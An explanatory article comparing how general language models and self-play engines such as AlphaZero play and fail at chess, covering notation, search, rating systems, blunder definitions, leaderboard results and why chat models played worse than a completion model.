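# Chess failures of general language models, compared with those of self-play engines

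## What does it mean for a language model to play chess?

General language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude learn to predict text from a large and varied body of writing. Nobody designed them to play chess, but that writing includes chess books, forum arguments and the records of a great many games, and the models learn a good deal of chess from it. The best now play at strong club level or above. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201, on a scale where the median grandmaster is at about 2730. Yet the same models make errors that no club player makes, such as trying to move a piece that is no longer on the board.

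A chess engine is a program built to play chess, with the rules written into its code. It normally searches ahead before it moves. Some engines, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, learned to judge positions by playing against themselves and never saw a human game. General language models learned chess from text written mostly by people. Chess is a good game for comparing the two because a strong engine can grade every move either one makes.

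### One position in three notations

Suppose White opens by pushing the king's pawn two squares, Black replies with the c-pawn, and White brings out a knight. Here is that opening as text:

```
PGN   1. e4 c5 2. Nf3
UCI   e2e4 c7c5 g1f3
FEN   rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

Most recorded chess games circulate in PGN, a format that the internet newsgroup rec.games.chess set out in its *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994). Letters name the columns from White's left, and numbers name the rows from White's side. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3. The notation leaves out where the knight came from, so a reader has to know that White's knights start on b1 and g1 and that only the one on g1 can reach f3.

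Some moves are harder to read because their notation depends on which moves are legal. The rec.games.chess guide has an example with white knights on c3 and g1, both within reach of e2. Normally the writer must add a letter to show which knight moves. But if a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to its king, plain "Ne2" is correct because only the g1 knight can legally move there, and the reader has to notice the pin to know which knight is meant.

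UCI notation, which engines use to communicate with other programs, gives a move's start and end squares but doesn't name the piece. Like standard algebraic notation, it records only changes to the board. To find the board state (where every piece stands, whose turn it is, and which castling and en passant rights remain), a model has to replay every move from the starting position. After forty moves by each side, that means eighty updates, and an early mistake can make all the later positions wrong.

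A FEN gives the board directly, so a model doesn't have to replay the moves. It lists the rows from Black's side to White's, with capitals for white pieces, small letters for black ones and digits for runs of empty squares. In the row for the third rank, "5N2" puts a white knight on f3, after five empty squares. After the board come the side to move ("w" or "b"), the castling rights, the en passant square if there is one, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number. The model still has to count squares and work out the columns, because vertically adjacent squares are far apart in the string. A FEN also doesn't show whether the position has occurred before, which matters for the rule on draws by repetition.

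Black has 22 legal moves here. None of the three lines lists them.

### How an engine chooses

An engine combines an evaluation, which turns a position into a number, with a search through possible continuations. In the simplest search, called minimax, the program tries each move, each reply, and so on, and evaluates the final positions. It then works backwards, assuming that White always picks the highest number and Black the lowest.

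Chess has too many possible moves for an engine to search all of them very far ahead. The FAQ of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, puts the practical limit of a full search at eight or perhaps ten half-moves, even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish goes much deeper by discarding most branches early. At depth 50 it searches about one and a half moves per turn on average, so it misses some short checkmates that a full search would find. An engine can therefore fail because of how it searches rather than what it learned.

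*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, whose neural network takes in the board and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position, preferring moves that look probable, score well and have had few visits. It averages the estimates it collects, so many of the network's errors cancel, whereas minimax can carry the largest single error back to the choice of move. AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

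Neither engine can play an illegal move. AlphaZero's network has outputs for 4,672 conceivable moves, and ordinary code sets the illegal ones to zero before the engine chooses. Because of this filter, an engine's perfect record of legal moves is no evidence of what its network has learned about the rules, and comparisons with language models should take that into account.

### How a language model chooses

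A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. A completion model, which continues the text it receives, may follow "1. e4 c5 2. Nf3" with "d6" because thousands of recorded games continue that way. Its training rewarded likely text, and a likely move is often a decent one. But nothing in this process prevents the model from writing "Bb4", which is common in other openings but illegal here because two of Black's own pawns block the bishop.

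Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In chess this can look like search, because the model names a candidate move, considers a reply and compares outcomes. But an engine's code updates the board after every imagined move, while a language model working without tools has to keep the imagined board correct itself, within its chain of thought.

How much help a model gets depends on the test set-up. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) starts a new conversation for every move and withholds the earlier ones. The model can ask for the current board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move in UCI notation. It loses the game if it fails three times in a row to produce a valid action, or takes ten conversational turns without moving. An illegal move here is a rather different failure from one by a completion model that has only a PGN to go on,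 because the model here could have asked for the list of legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues also found that results varied widely with the format of the prompt and conversation, so a legal-move rate (the share of moves that are legal at the first attempt) means little without a description of the set-up.

### Where the skill comes from

General language models learn chess from broad text that includes human games, while human-imitation networks learn it only from human games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes the best-known of these networks, Maia, which learned to predict the move a person of a given rating would play, even when that move was a mistake.

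Other networks train on positions that an engine has already evaluated, so they learn its evaluations without repeating its computation. Stockfish's network is one example. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Leela Chess Zero team supplied billions of positions for training it.

Self-play needs no examples at all. AlphaZero began with random moves and the rules. After each game, training adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

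```
(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²
```

Here z is the actual result and v is the result the network predicted, so the first term penalises bad predictions. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the probabilities the search produced by looking ahead. The last term keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training targets for the network. After 44 million training games, the engine played a 100-game match against Stockfish and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues also found that it had discovered, and often played, each of the twelve most popular human openings.

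Some systems mix these categories. Bhaskar and colleagues joined a Leela network to a small language model, and the combined system reached a rating of 2697. Much of its chess ability comes from the engine, so it is no longer a general language model in the sense that matters here.

### Measuring strength and error

Chess ratings mostly follow the Elo system or a relative of it. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating Q, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

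```
E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R) / 400))
```

When a player rated 2000 meets one rated 1800, the exponent is −0.5, and the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or about 0.76 points per game. Over a hundred games, that is about 76 points, perhaps from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so a rating has meaning only within a rating pool, the group of players who set the scale. Kolasani and colleagues tie their ratings to Chess.com through an engine with adjustable strength, while Bhaskar and colleagues compare theirs with Lichess blitz ratings, so the numbers in the two papers are not directly comparable. Small samples also make ratings imprecise. By the error formula in *LLM CHESS*, thirty games against an equal opponent leave a margin of error of about 124 points either way.

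For single moves the usual unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn, in which engines report their evaluations. Centipawns mislead when one side is far ahead. Lichess, a free chess server, converts them into winning chances with a curve that simplifies to

```
Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))
```

The constant reflects human results. In *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), the developer describes fitting it to 75,000 data points from games between players rated at least 2300. A level position comes out at 50%, which is best read as an expected score because many such games end in draws.

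If White gives away a knight in a level position, the evaluation falls from 0 to −300 centipawns and Win% drops from 50 to 24.9. If White is winning by 1000 centipawns and the same mistake reduces the lead to 700, Win% drops only from 97.5 to 92.9, and Lichess does not mark the move as an inaccuracy.

Lichess calls a move a blunder when winning chances fall by 0.3. It measures those chances on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, according to source code that users quoted in the forum thread *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?* The threshold is therefore 15 points of Win%. It is easily misread as 30, the figure Kolasani and colleagues use in *LLM CHESS*, citing the Lichess cutoffs. From a level position, a player has to give up about 1.7 pawns to blunder on Lichess and almost 3.8 pawns to blunder in *LLM CHESS*, where the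 lost knight above would count only as a "mistake". *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* uses a threshold of 10 percentage points and its own conversion table. Any table that compares blunder rates from these sources should note that their definitions differ.

Under the Lichess rule, a player whose Win% is already below 15 (roughly 4.7 pawns behind) has too little left to lose for a move to count as a blunder, apart from a special provision for forced checkmates. A player who is hopelessly lost by move fifteen may therefore still finish with a low blunder rate.

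### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot here means a recognisable class of positions in which a system plays far below its own normal strength. Superhuman Go engines, for instance, have lost to a plan that amateurs can carry out. A weak player who loses pieces in every kind of position has no blind spot in this sense.

Applying the definition requires separating a player's lapse from a position that is hard for everyone. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) offers a useful start. It defines the blunder potential of a position as the chance that a player choosing among the legal moves at random would blunder. It then considers a simple player who is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. If 10 of 30 legal moves are blunders and c is 15, this player blunders 10 times in 310, or about 3% of the time. If the same player blunders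 20% of the time in another class of positions with the same blunder potential, c has fallen to 2 there. A blind spot should appear in the data as a drop like this. The drop is only a rough guide, because two positions with equal blunder potential can differ a lot in how hard the right move is to find. One would also want to check that other players of the same strength do not do as badly in those positions.

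Training on a broad range of human games may give a system fewer blind spots than self-play, or only different ones. It might give fewer because people of every strength have played dubious openings, unsound sacrifices and endings that no good player would allow, while a self-play engine trains only on positions that arise from its own play and some added randomness. But human games often follow familiar patterns, and a model that learns to predict people's moves may also learn to repeat their oversights. Self-play can produce strange positions too, since AlphaZero's early games were random.

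A match between GPT and AlphaZero would not show what causes GPT's weaknesses, because the two differ in their input, their search, their protection against illegal moves and the games they learned from. Maia is a chess-only network like an engine's, but it learned from human games. If Maia and GPT share a weakness that AlphaZero lacks, the human games are a plausible cause. If only GPT has the weakness, the cause is more likely to be learning and playing chess through text.

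## How strong are general language models at chess?

The strongest general language models now play about as well as a good club player. On 15 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the language models on chessbenchllm, a public leaderboard that calculates ratings from full games, with a rating of 2243 at medium thinking effort. The scale approximates Lichess ratings for classical games, the slowest live games on that chess server. OpenAI's best entry was GPT-6 Astra at 1996, and Anthropic's was Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867.

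| Model (thinking effort) | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Wins–losses–draws | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 7–5–1 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 11–6–1 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 22–28–11 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 4–4–3 | 98.2% |
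| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (high) | 1584 | 1346–1822 | 13 | 9–4–0 | 99.8% |

The intervals are wide because games are expensive (about four dollars each for Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort) and most entries have played few of them. If the errors in two ratings are independent, the 247-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra has a margin of error of about 229 points. Gemini is probably the stronger player, but its lead could be anywhere from about 20 to 480 points. The 129-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 has a margin of about 250, so those two could easily be in the wrong order. Gemini 4 Carbon also has a high-effort entry, but its rating of 2101 is based on one game, which it lost.

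The site also gives rough estimates of the stronger models' equivalent FIDE ratings, which players earn in official tournaments: about 2132 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 1763 for GPT-6 Astra and 1652 for Claude Fable 5.2. At those ratings, Gemini would be among the best players at most clubs and Claude would be an ordinary one.

### Where the scale comes from

The leaderboard uses Glicko-2, a rating system related to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Four anchor players have fixed ratings, and every other rating depends on results against them or against other models on the list. The lowest anchor is a program that plays random moves, rated 400. The next two are versions of Maia, the network that imitates human players. Maia-1100 is rated 1628 and Maia-1900 is rated 1816. The numbers in their names are the ratings of the people whose moves each version learned to predict. The highest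 anchor is Eubos, an engine that searches ahead, rated 2357.

According to chessbenchllm, the anchors have played thousands of games at Lichess's classical time controls. But the random mover's rating of 400 is a convention, which the developer chose because Lichess ratings cannot go lower. No anchor is rated between 400 and 1628, so a rating in that range shows how a model ranks among other models more reliably than it shows which people the model could beat. Some models have negative ratings because the developer set no floor. At the other end of the scale, Eubos has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other, so games against it do little to separate the strongest models.

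The test set-up is fairly generous. Before each move, the model sees the position (as a FEN and as a drawn board), the earlier moves, the opponent's last move and its own previous chain of thought, but not a list of legal moves. After an illegal move it gets one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game.

That last rule explains why the random mover has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games on the leaderboard. A program that moves at random hardly ever checkmates, so most of those wins must be forfeits. On 18 December 2025, chessbenchllm recorded three losses by Gemini 2.5 Pro to the random mover, all through illegal moves and within 19 moves. Gemini 3 Flash at medium effort checkmated the same opponent four times that day.

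The developer predicts that language models would do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better than engines at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. The leaderboard can't test this, since its anchor engines don't study their opponents. The concern is still serious, because a model could be rated 2200 against engines and have a weakness that a much lower-rated human would learn to exploit.

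### From illegal moves to club strength

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began pitting it against Stockfish for fun. The grandmaster Luke McShane, in *LLM chess* (2025), recalls it making many elementary blunders and illegal moves. The chessbenchllm figures for models of that period fit his account. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a legal move at the first attempt only 48% of the time and won 15 of 299 games. GPT-4, from March 2023, did so 87% of the time and has a rating of 6. The completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, also from 2023, did far better, with a rating of 1643.

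Reasoning models were not immediately strong at chess. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues tested 13 language models over more than 800 games. None of them beat Maia-1100, and some lost to random play. By November 2026, twenty language-model entries on chessbenchllm were rated above Maia-1100, counting each effort setting of a model as a separate entry.

A well-known exhibition took place in August 2025, when Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, launched Game Arena, a site where language models play games against each other, with a three-day knockout chess tournament. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) lists the entrants as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 4 Opus, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that o3 won every game, beating Kimi K2, o4-mini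 and, in the final, Grok 4 by 4–0 each.

McShane annotated one game from that final, in which both models played the opening as well as a strong tournament player would, then made mistakes that would be bad even for a beginner. They began with ten moves of a heavily analysed line of the Sicilian Defence. Then o3, playing White, opened a diagonal by advancing a pawn, and Grok 4 used the diagonal to attack o3's queen with a bishop. Any club player would have moved the queen, but o3 developed a bishop to the square behind it, and Grok took the queen. Four moves later Grok captured a pawn with its own queen, which allowed a knight check that also attacked the queen, so Grok lost its queen too.

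Magnus Carlsen, then the world's top-ranked player, commented on the final and put Grok 4 at about 800 and o3 at about 1200, according to The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*. TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* reports that he compared Grok to a club player who has "learnt theory and literally knows nothing else". Kaggle's own estimates were much higher, at 1395 for Grok 4 and 1686 for o3, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). Carlsen was judging by eye from a few games, while Kaggle had more than forty games for each pair of models. A strong player may also focus on the worst moves, but a rating counts only results, and a blunder doesn't change the result if the opponent fails to punish it.

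In the chess results Game Arena published in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation (Kelly 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *Game Arena*. Each of the eleven models played forty games against every other model, twenty with each colour. A model saw the position in FEN notation and the full move history, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move it could try again up to three times, but it wasn't told what was wrong.

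| Model | Game Arena rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | 1217–1428 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 1205–1405 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928–1107 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1018 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163–323 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | fixed |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the rating of the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero, so Gemini 3 Pro's 1325 is its lead over DeepSeek V3.2 and can't be compared with a human rating. The differences between models are still meaningful. Gemini 3 Pro's 316-point lead over o3 corresponds to an expected score of about 86% for Gemini.

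When the models chose their own openings, they nearly always played the Sicilian, so the ranking may have measured how well each one had memorised a single opening. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reran the whole contest from twenty popular opening positions. The two Gemini models swapped places, ten points apart, and the rest of the order stayed the same.

By Stockfish's evaluations, the models were roughly level through the opening, and the gaps between them widened in the middlegame. Retries also came mainly later in the game. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of them came in the first half. The best-performing Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. A common reason for a retry was that a model in check proposed a move that left its king in check.

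### How much depends on thinking

Most current models let the user set how much reasoning they may write before answering. In chess, this setting can change a model's strength by more than the gap between a beginner and a strong club player. Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest example on chessbenchllm.

| Thinking effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
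| Minimal | 328 | 176–480 | 20 | 92.4% | $0.02 |
| Low | 649 | 517–781 | 36 | 94.6% | $0.13 |
| Medium | 1866 | 1662–2069 | 27 | 97.9% | $1.27 |
| High | 1755 | 1505–2004 | 18 | 98.3% | $2.46 |

The model plays about as well as the random mover at minimal effort and slightly better than Maia-1900 at medium effort. Its training is the same in both cases, so any chess knowledge it has is of little use until it can work through a position in writing. Some of the gain comes from making fewer illegal moves, which lose games. The share of first attempts that are legal rises from 92.4% to 97.9%. But that share rises by 2.2 percentage points from minimal to low effort and by 3.3 from low to medium, while the rating rises by 321 points and then by 1217. Better moves must therefore account for much of the second rating increase.

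More thinking doesn't always improve a model's play. One model's apparent drop from medium to high effort is well within the margin of error, so the benefit may level off for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 1225 at low effort to 1507 at medium, then stays near that level, with 1587 at high and 1495 at the highest setting. GPT-5.5 gains about 400 points from no thinking to low effort and nothing measurable after that, even at more than four dollars a game.

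The effort labels also mean different things for different models. At medium effort, Gemini 3 Pro has a rating of 623, more than 1200 points below the smaller Gemini 3 Flash at the same setting. At high effort, Pro's rating is 1963. A game by Pro at medium effort cost 26 cents, about a fifth of what Flash cost at that setting, even though Flash is cheaper to run, so Pro was evidently doing much less thinking. A rating is therefore close to useless without the effort setting, and even with the setting it helps to know how much the model wrote.

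Newer models need less thinking to reach a similar rating. Gemini 4 Carbon reaches 2150 at low effort for 15 cents a game. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released nine months earlier, reaches 2178 at high effort for $3.95 a game.

### Chess strength and general ability

General language models have become stronger at chess over several years, but their strength can fall sharply from one release to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from November 2025, has a chessbenchllm rating of 1430 at high effort after 39 games. GPT-5.5 came out five months later, and its best rating at any setting is 523, after 47 games. The intervals for the two ratings, 1277–1582 and 414–631, are far apart.

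Illegal moves can't be the main reason GPT-5.5 is rated lower than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 does have a lower legal-move rate (98.0% in its best entry, against 99.7% for GPT-5.1), but Claude Fable 5.2 plays legal moves almost as often as GPT-5.5, at 98.2%, and is rated more than 1300 points above it. Training priorities may be part of the explanation. The Independent reported that Elon Musk, commenting on Grok 4's performance in the Kaggle tournament, said its developer, xAI, had spent "almost no effort on chess". If chess gets little deliberate attention in training, a new model could unintentionally lose some of its predecessor's skill.

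Other measurements also show that models with similar general ability can differ widely at chess. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes the group's test of 100 new chess positions, each with a single best move. The positions come from games that start with six random moves by each side, after which Stockfish plays on at a randomly chosen strength, so no model can have seen them before. Epoch AI also combines results from many tests into a general capability score. Its page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists scores of 156 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 157 for GPT-5.2 and 156 for Claude Opus 4.6. The three models solve 51%, 60% and 21% of the chess puzzles, respectively.

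### Why do the ratings disagree?

Few models have as many ratings as o3, and its ratings vary widely. Kolasani and colleagues put it at 758 when it ran at low effort, Carlsen guessed 1200, chessbenchllm rates it 1334, and Kaggle estimated 1686. Such variation is normal in this field. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveys 13 papers on chess language models and finds that only five estimate a rating. These five use three different rating systems, and the survey concludes that their ratings cannot fairly be compared with each other or with ratings on Lichess or Chess.com.

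Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating varies widely between rankings. At high effort, it is rated 2178 on chessbenchllm and 2201 by Bhaskar and colleagues. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed it at 1869 on the AI Chess Leaderboard in April 2026. The site chessbench.ai rates it 1149, the level of a casual player.

The chessbenchllm leaderboard and chessbench.ai have similar names but are separate projects with separate ratings. ChessBench is a 2024 Google DeepMind dataset of positions with Stockfish's evaluations, for training chess-only networks, and it does not rate general language models. The chessbench.ai figures used here come from an essay also called *ChessBench* (2026), which Anthropic's Claude wrote in July 2026 from the site's published rankings. In it, Claude argues that language models lack an adequate internal model of the board, and gives few details of how the site runs its games.

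| Model | chessbenchllm, November 2026 | chessbench.ai, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 (high), 2037 (medium) | 1149 |
| GPT-5.5 | 523 (low), 501 (highest) | 1119 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1889 (medium) | 1100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1148 (high), 172 (no thinking) | 1029 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2018 (medium) | 1015 |

In this table, GPT-5.5 is ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash on chessbench.ai but about 1500 points behind it on chessbenchllm. Different rating pools cannot explain this by themselves, because a change of scale alone would leave the models in the same order. Something about the games must also differ. This weakens the evidence for GPT-5.5's decline, since the model may be unusually bad at handling chessbenchllm's set-up rather than at chess.

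A difference in thinking effort could produce a gap this large. Gemini 3 Pro, the immediate predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, loses 1340 points when thinking effort drops from high to medium. But Gemini 3.1 Pro itself loses only 141 points, so chessbench.ai would have to be running it below medium to produce the gap. The *ChessBench* essay doesn't give the settings, so this is a guess.

The essay reports that Claude Opus made legal moves only 8% of the time on chessbench.ai until it received a list of legal moves. On chessbenchllm, every version of Claude Opus, going back to 2024, makes legal moves at least 85% of the time without such a list. A gap that large almost certainly means that the two sites show the models different things, ask for moves in different formats, or count illegal moves differently, but it is not known which.

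The rule on illegal moves can greatly affect a model's results. Suppose a model makes 95% of its moves legally at the first attempt, each attempt is independent, and a game lasts 40 moves. The model forfeits 87% of its games if the first illegal move loses, and 60% if the second one in a game loses, as under FIDE rules. Under Game Arena's rule, which requires four failures in a row on the same move, it forfeits about one game in 4,000. Real failures are not independent, because a model that has misread the board will often misread it again, but the three rules would still rank in the same order.

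How many rating points a model loses through forfeits also depends on its opponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coherence score on chessbench.ai, which combines the share of legal moves with the share of games free of illegal ones, is 0.810, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. If it forfeited 19% of its games, its score against opponents of its own strength would fall from 50% to 40.5%, a loss of about 67 rating points. Against very weak opponents, it would win almost all its other games and score about 81%. Under the Elo formula, that score puts a player about 250 points above its opponents, however strong the player really is. A model of grandmaster strength with this forfeit rate would therefore be rated about 1150 if its opponents averaged 900.

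By that arithmetic, 1149 and 2178 could both be valid results for the same model. It is unknown whether this explains the difference, because the essay doesn't give the opponents' ratings or specify whether every illegal move loses the game.

The two higher figures are within 25 points of each other, but this agreement may be partly luck. Bhaskar and colleagues tie their scale to Lichess blitz ratings, while chessbenchllm uses classical ones, which form a different pool. The two sources also differ on GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort. Bhaskar and colleagues rate it at 2071, far above chessbenchllm's rating of 1587 and its interval of 1416–1758.

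Puzzles test chess skill without opponents or forfeits. Five people tried samples of 20 positions from Epoch AI's test. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and a player rated 1700 solved 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 51% of the full set, which is slightly easier than the samples, so it did about as well as the player rated 1700. The comparison is rough because it involves so few people and puzzles, and the model could write far more before answering than a person can think in a few minutes. Still, the result is evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro understands chess better than a casual player does.

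This doesn't mean the model plays whole games at 1700 or above. GPT-5.2 solves more of the puzzles than Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet its chessbenchllm rating at high effort is 1072, with a legal-move rate of 99.7%. A puzzle requires one good move from a position supplied in full, while a game requires forty or more reasonable moves, and one move that loses the queen can outweigh all the good ones.

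## How does a language model learn chess from human games?

A language model learns chess as it learns everything else in its training text, by predicting what comes next. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it works through game records a few characters at a time, and training adjusts the network to give the actual continuation a higher probability p. The penalty for each prediction, in bits, is

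```
loss = −log₂ p(the text that actually came next)
```

The model can only lower its penalty on game records by getting better at guessing people's moves. Knowing chess helps it do that, even though this formula contains nothing about chess.

Many games share the same openings, so a model can play them well just by learning which moves usually come next. This stops working later in the game. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small chess models on human games from Lichess and found that most middlegame positions after about move 16 occurred only once in their data. To predict moves there, a model needs to learn patterns that carry over from one position to another.

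Learning the rules improves a model's predictions of human moves the most. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves. A model that has learned chess notation but not the rules might spread probability evenly over 2,000 conceivable moves, for a loss (the prediction error that training reduces) of 11 bits. Spreading it over only the 30 legal moves lowers the loss to 4.9 bits. If the model also learns which moves people tend to play and gives the actual move a 40% chance, the loss is 1.3 bits. So training strongly rewards a model for learning how the pieces move, even if no text states the rules.

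The training benefit of avoiding illegal moves shrinks as the model improves. Putting 1% of its probability on illegal moves adds only 0.014 bits per move to the model's loss. Rules that rarely matter, such as en passant, have little effect on the total loss, so a model can learn them poorly and still predict most games well.

Game records also contain patterns that reflect tactics. PGN marks a check with a plus sign and a capture with an "x". After "Nc7+", where a white knight attacks the king and a rook in the corner, the record often continues with a king move and then "Nxa8". A model can learn to expect this sequence without reading the word "fork", but to use it in a new game, the model needs some information about where the rook is. In *Checking out models*, Yusuf describes a small model that learned only from PGN text, reached a rating of about 1300 and developed an internal representation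 of the board.

### The completion model that beat its successors

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model meant for ordinary English text. The same day, Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter that the model played chess at around 1800 Elo. It beat a level of Stockfish that Slatton put at 1700, lost respectably to one at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. Slatton's earlier attempt at a chess bot, which used GPT-4 with detailed prompts, board descriptions and written reasoning, had lost badly to an engine that looked one half-move ahead.

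The computer scientist Mathieu Acher set out to reproduce the claim. In *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), he called the results intriguing but disagreed with a follow-up post that presented them as an answer to people who doubt that language models can reason. He estimated the model's rating at around 1700, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026).

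On chessbenchllm, the model is rated 1643 after 118 games, with an interval of 1545–1741, about level with Maia-1100. 99.6% of its moves are legal. No language model released before Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, is rated higher, so its lead lasted about 26 months. It is still the leaderboard's best model without reasoning, almost 1000 points ahead of GPT-5.2, the best entry labelled "no thinking". A chat version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 is rated −250.

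In *Playing chess with large language models*, Nicholas Carlini (2023) gave the model the start of a PGN and asked for the next move. The header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. The model never produced an illegal move over at least a few thousand moves. The closest it came was after an opponent castled kingside, which PGN writes as "O-O". The model continued with "-O", which changed the opponent's move to "O-O-O", castling queenside. Carlini's prompt had no space after "O-O" to show that the move was complete.

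Carlini also tested the model on several thousand Lichess puzzles. The puzzle files give the position only as a FEN, but the model played well only when it had the full game text, so Carlini looked up the game behind each puzzle and supplied all the earlier moves. The model solved one puzzle rated 2600, in which the right move appears to lose the queen. It failed some trivial puzzles, including one where it only had to push a pawn.

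In *ChessArena*, Liu and colleagues cite Carlini's work and add that deeper analysis showed the model relying on memorised patterns. But the model played well in a few dozen games against Carlini, in positions that had never occurred online. It can't have been copying whole games, although it could have been combining familiar patterns.

### Why did later chat models play worse?

GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 in most respects, yet its chessbenchllm rating is only 6. The main explanations for gaps like this are the chess games in a model's training data, the extra training that turns a completion model into a chat assistant, and the format in which a chat model receives the game.

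OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) states in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, and only games with players rated 1800 or higher. The records contained the moves people played, including their mistakes. The appendix doesn't give the number of games, and it covers only GPT-4, so the common belief that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from a similar collection is an inference.

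The software developer Simon Willison (*OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, 2024) thinks this disclosure explains why no model from another company had shown any talent for chess by late 2024. He may be right that good data is necessary, but a lack of it can't explain GPT-4's weakness, because GPT-4 was trained on the games.

In November 2024, a blogger who writes as Dynomight ran two sets of experiments on this question. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes the first, which matched a range of models against Stockfish on a low setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was competitive. If an OpenAI model failed to produce a legal move in ten attempts, Dynomight picked one at random so that the model didn't forfeit the game.

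That experiment is evidence against chat training as the whole explanation. Other companies' completion models also played chess poorly, though they should have played well if chat training were the only cause. The gap between completion and chat versions was much smaller in those model families than in OpenAI's.

Dynomight's second set of experiments tried to recover the missing skill in GPT-4o, a chat model, by changing the prompt. According to Willison, two changes helped most:

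- Dynomight included three examples of a game so far and a valid next move.
- Dynomight had the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own.

GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct after enough work on the prompt. Dynomight theorizes that a completion model naturally continues a game record with a good move, and that presenting the same task as a conversation makes the play much worse.

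Repeating the moves could help in at least two ways. It puts an ordinary game record directly before the answer, so the model is again continuing the kind of text in its pretraining data. It also gives the model more computation, since the network runs again for every piece of text it writes, and the model could use some of that computation to work out the board position. An experiment could separate the two effects by having the model write the same amount of irrelevant text before its move instead.

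Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing. Better evidence on fine-tuning comes from *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a project from a training programme for AI safety researchers in the winter of 2023–24. It compared two ways of fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo on chess. One gave the model the game so far as a single block of moves, and the other gave it the same moves as alternating messages between a user and an assistant. The model played much better with the single block. Since the starting model and the information were the same, the format caused the difference, and fine-tuning on the alternating messages didn't eliminate it.

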